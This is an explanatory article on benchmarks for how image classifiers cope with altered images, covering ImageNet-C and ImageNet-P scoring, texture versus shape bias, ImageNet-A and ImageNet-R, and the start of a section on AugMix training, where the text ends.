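# ImageNet-C and related tests of how image classifiers cope with altered images

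## How ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P alter images and score classifiers

ImageNet-C is a set of deliberately damaged photographs for testing image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by adding noise, blur, weather effects and compression to ordinary test photographs. They then counted how many more mistakes well-known classifiers of the time made on the damaged versions. They also published ImageNet-P, a set of short image sequences in which a photograph changes very slightly from one frame to the next, to measure how often these small changes alter a classifier's answer.

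Both sets start from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition on it, which began in 2010 and attracted more than fifty institutions. According to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the source of the VGG networks discussed below, the competition data cover 1,000 classes, with 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for a test whose labels the organisers withhold. The usual score is top-1 error, the percentage of images for which the classifier's first choice is wrong. Top-5 error counts a mistake only if the right answer is missing from the classifier's five best guesses. Researchers without the test labels generally report results on the validation images, which Hendrycks and Dietterich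 altered to make their sets.

A low top-1 error on ImageNet's photographs is good evidence that a classifier will do well on new photographs of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on other images. Fog, frost, bad light and low-quality compression can all alter the images from a car's camera, for example. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. An image is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data, so the same image can be out-of-distribution for one model and not for another. A foggy, grainy picture is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on ImageNet, but may not be for one trained on a few billion pictures from the web.

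### Average cases and worst cases

When Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote their paper, many researchers used "robustness" to mean only resistance to adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image with a small distortion that an attacker has computed to make a particular classifier fail. Fog may well make a classifier fail too, but nobody has designed it to do so.

The difference is easy to state in symbols. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from a distribution $D$, and let $c$ be a corruption from a set $C$. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

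$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big].$$

Read it from the inside out: pick one corruption, find the fraction of corrupted images that the classifier gets right, then average over corruptions. In principle the average gives each corruption a weight according to how common it is in the world. In practice ImageNet-C weights its corruptions equally, which is a convention and not a measurement. Adversarial robustness puts a minimum where the average was:

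$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the added distortion, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size, and $b$ is a small budget that the size may not exceed. As written, the formula uses one $\delta$ for all images, but attackers usually compute a new one for each image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition that allows for this, based on the set of all images that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside that set, and adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies more than some distance $\epsilon$ from it.

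Average-case and worst-case errors are more closely related than they seem, at least for noise. Ford and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, one whose boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane. Suppose it errs on 1% of the noisy versions of an image, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel value. The nearest error is then about 0.23 away from the clean image. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy version is about 5.54 away, so an attacker could cause an error with a change less than one-twentieth that size. Neural networks are not linear, but the ones that Ford and colleagues measured came out near the linear prediction.

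The link is weaker for other kinds of damage, so one can't infer how a classifier will handle fog from its resistance to attack. Ford and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on adversarial examples, using small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. It did better than an ordinary classifier on noise and blur, but much worse on the most severe change of contrast, where its accuracy was 55.3% compared with 85.7% for the ordinary classifier.

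### How ImageNet-C is built

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruptions in four groups and gave each five severity levels. That makes 75 altered versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million test images. The alterations do not depend on the classifier being tested. Some corruptions imitate the effects of specific physical causes. Gaussian noise appears in low light, impulse noise (stray coloured specks) can come from bit errors, and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also added random variation within a severity level, so that each photograph gets its own fog cloud, for example.

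The table lists the corruptions. The percentages are AlexNet's top-1 errors, averaged over the five severity levels. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, is the baseline for scoring.

| Group | Test corruptions, with AlexNet's error | Extra corruption for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% | Gaussian blur |
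| Weather | Snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast 85.3%, elastic stretching 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG compression 60.7% | Saturation |

Because training on the 15 test corruptions is discouraged, ImageNet-C provides four extra ones for tuning a method before the real test. The test is meant to show how a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen before, and earlier experiments had found that networks trained on one type of blur did not learn to cope with others. A network trained on the 15 test corruptions could therefore score well and still fail on a new one. The first draft of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 altered versions. The 2019 paper only discourages it, but requires researchers to state clearly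 whether they have trained on the test corruptions. They may use any other training images, along with standard cropping and mirroring and distortions outside the list, such as uniform noise.

### From error rates to a single score

A plain average of error rates over the 15 corruptions would be simple to compute, but the corruptions differ a good deal in difficulty. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error is

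$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the average of the 15 Corruption Errors is the mean Corruption Error, or mCE. Papers give it as a percentage, usually without the percent sign. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by construction, a lower figure is better, and a figure above 100 means more errors than AlexNet made.

A classifier's mCE can differ from its raw error rate on corrupted images. ResNet-50, the 50-layer convolutional network that most later studies take as their baseline, has an mCE of 76.7 in the 2019 paper. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that a plain ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean images and 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly, so its raw error on ImageNet-C is about 61%.

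Dividing by AlexNet's error also affects how much an improvement lowers the score. If a new method classifies ten more images in every hundred correctly under changed brightness, the Corruption Error for brightness falls by about 18 points. The same improvement under impulse noise lowers that Corruption Error by only about 11, because AlexNet's error is larger there. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would do in AlexNet's place, and later researchers have used others. The mCE in *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, averages over 49 corruptions and uses a different reference model, so it is not comparable with an mCE from 2019.

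There is a further complication. A classifier that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will probably make fewer on foggy ones too, simply because it is a better classifier. To separate this from robustness proper, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error from the error at every severity level, for the classifier and for AlexNet alike:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}.$$

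The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

Suppose that under some corruption AlexNet misclassifies 80% of images and ResNet-50 misclassifies 64%, averaged over the five severity levels. These two figures are invented, but the error rates on clean images, 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50, are real. ResNet-50's Corruption Error is 64/80, or 80%. Its relative Corruption Error instead compares how much each model's error rises from clean to corrupted images. AlexNet's rises by 80 − 43.5 = 36.5 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 64 − 23.9 = 40.1, which gives 40.1/36.5, or about 110%. ResNet-50 is therefore more accurate than AlexNet on the corrupted images, but its accuracy fell by more percentage points.

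The same split is wider in the real figures for JPEG compression, where ResNet-50 has a Corruption Error of 77 and a relative Corruption Error of 132.

ResNet-50's high relative Corruption Error should count only partly against it, because a network that is more accurate on unaltered images has more accuracy to lose. AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 points and ResNet-50 can lose 76.1, so a corruption that reduced both to zero accuracy would give ResNet-50 a relative Corruption Error of about 135. Higher starting accuracy doesn't explain everything, though. ResNet-50's worst relative figure, 146, is for elastic stretching, where even AlexNet still gets about a third of the images right.

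### What the 2019 results showed

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks from several years of research, all trained on clean ImageNet images. All figures in this table are percentages, and lower is better.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
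| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE rose slightly, to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed" and that the improvement in mCE came mostly from better accuracy in general.

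The famous claim is true of the line from AlexNet through VGG to ResNet, but false of the best networks in the same paper, which are in the lower half of the table. DenseNet and ResNeXt are later designs that combine the features of different layers more thoroughly than ResNet does. ResNeXt-50 has a clean error only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower. DenseNet-121 does worse than ResNet-50 on clean images but better on corrupted ones. ResNeXt-101, with a relative mCE of 80.1, loses about a fifth less accuracy than AlexNet when images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich report these gains and suggest that still larger networks may improve further. Scores have improved a lot since then. In *DINOv3* (2025), the image model of that name has an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 (lower is better) and classifies 88.4% of clean images correctly.

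In their 2019 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich tried running a denoising algorithm on each picture before giving it to ResNet-50, but this worsened the mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the algorithm removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise. Evening out the contrast of each picture worked better, lowering the mCE to 74.5. The denoiser might have seemed helpful if the test had included only noisy pictures.

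A single average can hide large differences between corruptions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) lists a ResNet-50 trained on speckle noise, one of the four permitted extra corruptions. Its mCE of 68.3 is more than eight points better than the baseline's, but nearly three quarters of the gain comes from the three noise corruptions, which resemble speckle noise. It does no better than the baseline on zoom blur and fog. The paper also lists a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial examples, with an mCE of 94.0. Its Corruption Error on fog is 118, worse than AlexNet's.

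### ImageNet-P and the stability of answers

ImageNet-P drops the question of whether the answer is correct. Its target is perturbation robustness,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small change to the image from a set $\mathcal{E}$. The correct label $y$ no longer appears inside the inner bracket; the formula compares the classifier's answer with its own answer to the unaltered picture.

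For each validation photograph Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. In a translation sequence, for instance, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time, and every frame is still a perfectly good photograph. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the top prediction changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each,

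$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{\#\{(k,t):\ f(x_{k,t+1})\neq f(x_{k,t})\}}{m\,(n-1)},$$

where $x_{k,t}$ is frame $t$ of sequence $k$. The top line counts the steps at which the prediction changes, and the bottom line counts all the steps there are.

For the two kinds of noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each noisy frame with the clean photograph that starts the sequence. Every noisy frame is made by adding noise to that photograph, so frame 12 is no more closely related to frame 11 than to frame 25. In the other sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the previous one, so they compare neighbouring frames.

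As with ImageNet-C, the classifier's figure for each perturbation is divided by AlexNet's, and the average of the results is the mean Flip Rate, or mFR. ResNet-50 has an mFR of 58.0 and ResNeXt-101 has one of 43.2, so stability improved a good deal after AlexNet, but it was still poor in absolute terms. ResNet-18 changed its prediction at 15.6% of the steps in the scaling sequences, or nearly five times over thirty steps, even though the object only grew or shrank a little.

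A classifier with a low flip rate is not necessarily good, since one that answered "goldfish" to every picture would have a flip probability of zero. Classifiers with a lower mCE are also not always more stable. VGG-19 does worse than ResNet-18 on corrupted images (an mCE of 88.9 against 84.7) but flips less often (an mFR of 66.9 against 72.8). Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial examples, cut flip probabilities by 41% on a smaller version of the test, even though attackers had already found ways around the defence.

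### Comparing scores from different papers

The five severity levels are not a common scale, so "robust up to level 3" means different things for different corruptions. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied corruptions of the ImageNet-C type to another set of photographs and measured how far each result departed from the original. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a lower number means more distortion. At level 3 it is 12.9 for brightness and 24.5 for pixelation. For elastic stretching it rises from 12.8 at level 2 to 18.7 at level 3, so by this measure the picture is closer to the original at the higher severity level. Becker and colleagues add that such measures describe how distorted an image is and do not predict how hard it is to recognise.

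The file format of ImageNet-C can greatly affect a classifier's score. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds a little JPEG damage to each image's intended corruption. Ford and colleagues compared these files with the same corruptions applied directly in the computer's memory. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, a network trained on Gaussian noise was right 57% of the time in memory and 10% of the time on the files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore counts the in-memory and on-disk versions as separate tests.

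The baseline score also varies between papers. A standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 in the 2019 ImageNet-C paper but 80.6 in *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), which proposes training on mixtures of altered images. The clean error is 23.9% in both. The difference probably comes from the training code. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports 76.7 for ResNet-50 in its main comparison, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention there that a ResNet-50 they trained "with a different codebase" scored 80.6. For the larger ResNet-152, the two figures are 69.3 and 74.0.

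AugMix lowers the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 in the paper that introduced it, a gain of 12.2 points, and from 76.7 to 65.3 in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, a gain of 11.4. The gains are similar, but the baselines differ by about four points, which is as large as some published improvements. A gain is therefore meaningful only when measured against the baseline in the same paper. Combining the baseline from one paper with the AugMix result from the other would give a gain of 8.3 or 15.3 points, depending on which paper supplied the baseline.

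## What stylised images, artworks and misclassified photographs revealed

An ImageNet-C score shows how often a classifier fails on damaged photographs, but not which features of a picture it relies on. Between November 2018 and June 2020, researchers published further test sets that provide evidence about those features. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the surface texture of ImageNet's photographs. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a classifier got wrong, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet's objects.

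### Replacing the texture of a photograph

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of the two a classifier used. BagNet, a modified ResNet-50, processes only small patches and cannot use the spatial relations between distant parts of a picture. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, its top five guesses include the right answer for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Such results had already given reason to doubt the common view that convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet-50, combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

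Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, removed the original textures by style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the manner of another. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. The technique works on feature maps, the grids of numbers that record where a neural network detects each feature. If $x$ is a feature map of the photograph and $s$ the matching map of the painting, each with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new map is

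$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(s).$$

Style transfer replaces the average and spread of values in each of the photograph's feature maps with those from the painting, but keeps the pattern of high and low values. Another network then turns the new maps back into a picture. A lemur roughly keeps its outline, but brushstrokes replace its fur. The brushstrokes carry no information about the class because the painting was chosen at random.

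Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on one kind of image and tested it on the other. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

| Training images | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6% | 79.0% |

What a network learns from stylised images seems to carry over to ordinary photographs much better than the reverse. The comparison is uneven, though, because Geirhos and colleagues started the stylised training from a network already trained on ImageNet. BagNet provides cleaner evidence that small patches are no longer enough once the original textures are gone. With 9-pixel patches, it reached only 10.0% accuracy when trained and tested on stylised images.

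### Cats with elephant skin

To test whether a classifier relies more on shape or texture, Geirhos and colleagues made a separate set of 1,280 images in which the two conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories. All four networks in the main test had classified every source picture correctly. They also used a different style transfer method from the one used to make Stylized-ImageNet, so that a network trained on that dataset would not have an unfair advantage.

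Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, is

$$\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}},$$

where the two counts are the answers that match the shape and the answers that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's figure to 81%.

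The shape bias formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that their ResNet-50 named the shape for 11.7% of these images and the texture for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. The network gave some other answer for about 40% of the images.

The network trained on stylised images also coped better than the ordinary one with noise, low contrast and almost every other distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried, although its training included none of them. The exception was blur, where it did worse, with a Corruption Error of 88.8 on ImageNet-C's defocus blur compared with 74.7 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges.

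They suggested that the general improvement came from the classifier's use of shape, since noise, rain and snow easily spoil a texture but leave the object's shape much the same.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

Convolutional networks can learn shape if their training rewards it. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. The networks had to identify the large letter in one experiment and the small one in the other, and both learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, a different way of combining information across a picture, hardly changed its shape bias (20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matching convolutional network).

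Random cropping, a standard step in training ImageNet classifiers, turned out to matter more. A crop may cover as little as 8% of the picture, and one that small may well show a cat's fur but not its overall shape. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They then went back to random crops and altered the training images in ordinary ways. Colour distortion, blur and noise together raised the shape bias to 36.1%, and excluding crops smaller than 64% of the picture raised it to 48.7%. Stronger alterations and longer training raised it to 62.2% without any paintings, but top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

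The preference for texture therefore comes largely from the training images and how programmers prepare them. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference in a network trained on Open Images, another large collection of photographs, so it isn't peculiar to ImageNet. ResNet-50 also has a good deal of information about shape, though it makes little use of it in its answers. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the shape category from ResNet-50's internal activity, and it was right 66.2% of the time, where guessing would give 6.25%.

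### Whether shape bias makes a classifier robust

Geirhos and colleagues' own results already gave some reason to doubt their explanation. The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, but its mCE was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. The mCE fell to 69.3 only when the training set combined stylised and ordinary images.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation directly in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* To teach shape without style transfer, they used edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines computed from photographs, with almost no texture. They trained small ResNets to recognise 20 ImageNet classes, first on altered images and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. Each network classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly.

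The table shows their answers on 100 images with conflicting cues and their average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The shape bias values come from applying the formula above to the counts.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
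| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps more than tripled the network's shape bias but made the network slightly worse on corrupted images. The most robust network, in the last row, had a lower shape bias than any other network trained on altered images. The four more robust networks were all trained with style transfer. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that style transfer works as a strong form of data augmentation, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as those taken from paintings.

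The paper measures shape bias by the number of shape answers, which ranks the network trained on edge maps above the one trained on stylised photographs (46 against 34). The shape-bias formula reverses that order. But the most important comparison, between training on edge maps and training on no altered images, comes out the same by either measure, so the conclusion that shape bias alone is not enough to make a classifier robust still holds.

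### Whether the networks rely on texture at all

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the conflict images do not properly separate shape from texture. The bottle "texture", for instance, is a picture of many bottles side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" may be recognising the shape of the small bottles. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also reports that the images separate the two cues imperfectly.

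Burgert and colleagues add that style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so texture covers more of the picture than shape does. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. In an earlier control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore shape and choose the texture, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias. This only partly answers the concern about the icons, because they used the same ones.

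Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested 20 people on the same pictures. They broke up the overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6-by-6 grid to break up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges. The figures below show accuracy as a percentage of what the same classifier or people scored on the unaltered pictures.

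| | Overall shape broken | Local shape broken | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude from the second row that ordinary convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, not texture. The drop to 27.6% is hard to explain if the network uses texture alone, because fur still looks like fur after shuffling. But by the paper's own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so one would expect shuffling to do more harm. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

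Comparisons between people and networks are safer within a column, where both saw the same pictures. When the texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so the network depends on texture more than people do. It also depends more on local shape. The title of the 2025 paper is therefore too strong, but so is the claim that these networks use only texture. They rely heavily on small details of both texture and shape, though better training reduces this reliance considerably.

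### ImageNet-A and the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong

Style transfer produces pictures that people don't see in ordinary life. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) wanted difficult but unaltered photographs for *Natural Adversarial Examples*. ImageNet's own test photographs tend to be clear close-ups, and a classifier can sometimes get them right for a bad reason, such as labelling a photograph "cow" whenever it detects a green pasture.

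Hendrycks and colleagues used adversarial filtration, keeping only the images that a chosen model gets wrong. They picked 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that any mistake would be a serious one, and downloaded photographs from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. For dragonflies they began with 81,413 pictures. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each and threw out a picture if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925. They then allowed the same misclassification to appear at most 15 times, which left 1,452, and chose 80 clear pictures from these by hand. The finished set has 7,500 photographs across all 200 classes.

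The selection method guarantees that ResNet-50 scores low on this set. The score also doesn't show how often ResNet-50 fails on dragonflies in general, because the first filter removed 89% of the pictures and the final 80 are about one in a thousand of the original pictures. The evidence of a shared weakness comes from networks that were not used in the selection.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
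|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 (larger version) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard ImageNet photographs from these 200 classes right. DenseNet-121 has a different design from ResNet-50 but still misclassified nearly all the photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%, based on their own graduate students, who had memorised the classes.

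Architecture made a large difference. Res2Net, a ResNet variant that handles several scales within each block, did far better than ResNet at a similar depth. DeiT-base, a transformer with no convolutions, did better still, though its training also used strong data augmentation. Part of its lead may come from how the photographs were selected, because networks that resemble ResNet-50 tend to make the same mistakes, and DeiT does not resemble it much. A bigger network trained on far more images had already scored higher, at 83.7%, before DeiT appeared.

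Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and described some typical errors. Classifiers mistook a feeder for a hummingbird, and associated snow with shovels and wood with nails. Their predictions for successive frames of a swimming alligator jumped between unrelated classes. The researchers also built ImageNet-O, a companion set of 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of those classes.

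### How much of the difficulty is background

The hummingbird feeder suggests that the surroundings mislead the classifier. Li, Li and colleagues followed this up in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). They noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, surrounded by clutter or in odd places, such as a stingray on a shore. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each picture and removed 127 pictures that showed objects of several categories or nothing recognisable, including an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance in it.

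When Li and colleagues cropped the remaining 7,373 pictures to the boxes, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the classifier takes pictures of a fixed size. To separate these effects, they also tested the crops with the object at about its original size. Accuracy was then 16.94%, so they attribute about 17 points of the gain to removing the background and the other eight or so to enlarging the object.

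These figures probably overstate the effect. ResNet-50 began at zero because the pictures were selected from those it had misclassified, so changing them could raise its score but not lower it. The other networks are a better guide, and they also improved. ResNeXt-101 went from 5.85% to 34.80%, and EfficientNet-B7, a much stronger network, went from 38.09% to 49.29%.

Backgrounds explain only some of the errors. Li and colleagues made another set of 3,286 cropped pictures, leaving out very small objects and keeping only pictures that ResNet-50 still got wrong. Their best network classified 49.57% of these correctly. Two people who were first trained on the classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. With most of the distractions gone, the networks still have much more difficulty than people with unusual poses and partly hidden objects.

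### ImageNet-R and pictures of things in other forms

The instructions for collecting the original ImageNet allowed only photographs, not paintings or drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R from artworks and other renditions instead. They searched mainly on Flickr for the name of a class together with a word such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery", "tattoo" or "toy". Paid workers selected the pictures that matched the search, such as a cartoon of a lighthouse, and graduate students checked the labels again. Hendrycks and colleagues also added line drawings from an existing set of sketches. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions in 200 classes, which they chose partly because renditions of them were easy to find. Paintings of strawberries, for example, are much more common than paintings of radiators.

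ResNet-50 gets 63.9% of these pictures wrong, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same classes. (Its usual error of 23.9% is for all 1,000 classes, many of which are hard to tell apart.) The much deeper ResNet-152 still gets 58.7% of the renditions wrong. Unlike the images in ImageNet-A, these were not selected because a classifier got them wrong, so ResNet-50's error can be fairly compared with those of other networks.

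Hendrycks and colleagues regard the result as support for the texture-bias explanation, since renditions have unfamiliar textures and training on images with distorted textures lowers the error. The result fits that explanation, but a cartoon also exaggerates an animal's shape, an origami crane simplifies it, and both change the colours and the background. The 56-point gap between photographs and renditions reflects all these changes as well as the change in texture. Mummadi and colleagues also showed that, for corruptions, varied training images can help for reasons other than shape bias.

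## How AugMix and DeepAugment train against unseen corruptions

Training a classifier on damaged photographs works very well for the kind of damage in the training set and often badly for other kinds. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of ResNet-50 on one distortion each and had them sort pictures into 16 categories. Each network consistently beat people on the distortion it was trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts each pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance on uniform noise.

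Training on several distortions at once didn't solve the problem of unseen distortions. Geirhos and colleagues found that one network could learn eight distortions well. But when they left uniform or salt-and-pepper noise out of the training, accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14%. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise gets more than 70%.

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took a VGG-16 network trained on sharp photographs and trained it further on a single strong defocus blur. Its top-5 accuracy rose from 61.0% to 88.4% on that blur, but fell from 83.3% to 28.0% on horizontal motion blur and from 90.9% to 16.1% on sharp photographs. They then tried a mixture of sharp photographs and photographs blurred along many different random paths to simulate camera shake. This network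 scored 88.5% on the motion blur, 82.4% on the defocus blur and 90.6% on sharp photographs. Training on varied images apparently prepares a network for new kinds of damage better than training on uniform ones, and AugMix takes this idea much further.

### How AugMix alters an image

AugMix starts with simple operations such as rotating a picture, sliding it sideways, reducing its number of colour levels (posterising) or inverting its brightest pixels (solarising). Hendrycks and colleagues took these from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the best combination of alterations. They removed the contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (blanking out part of a picture) operations because these overlap or might overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. They also used no noise or blur.

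For each training picture $x$, the program builds three chains. A chain consists of one, two or three randomly chosen operations, applied one after another at random strengths. The program then blends the three results, pixel by pixel, and blends that mixture with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x).$$

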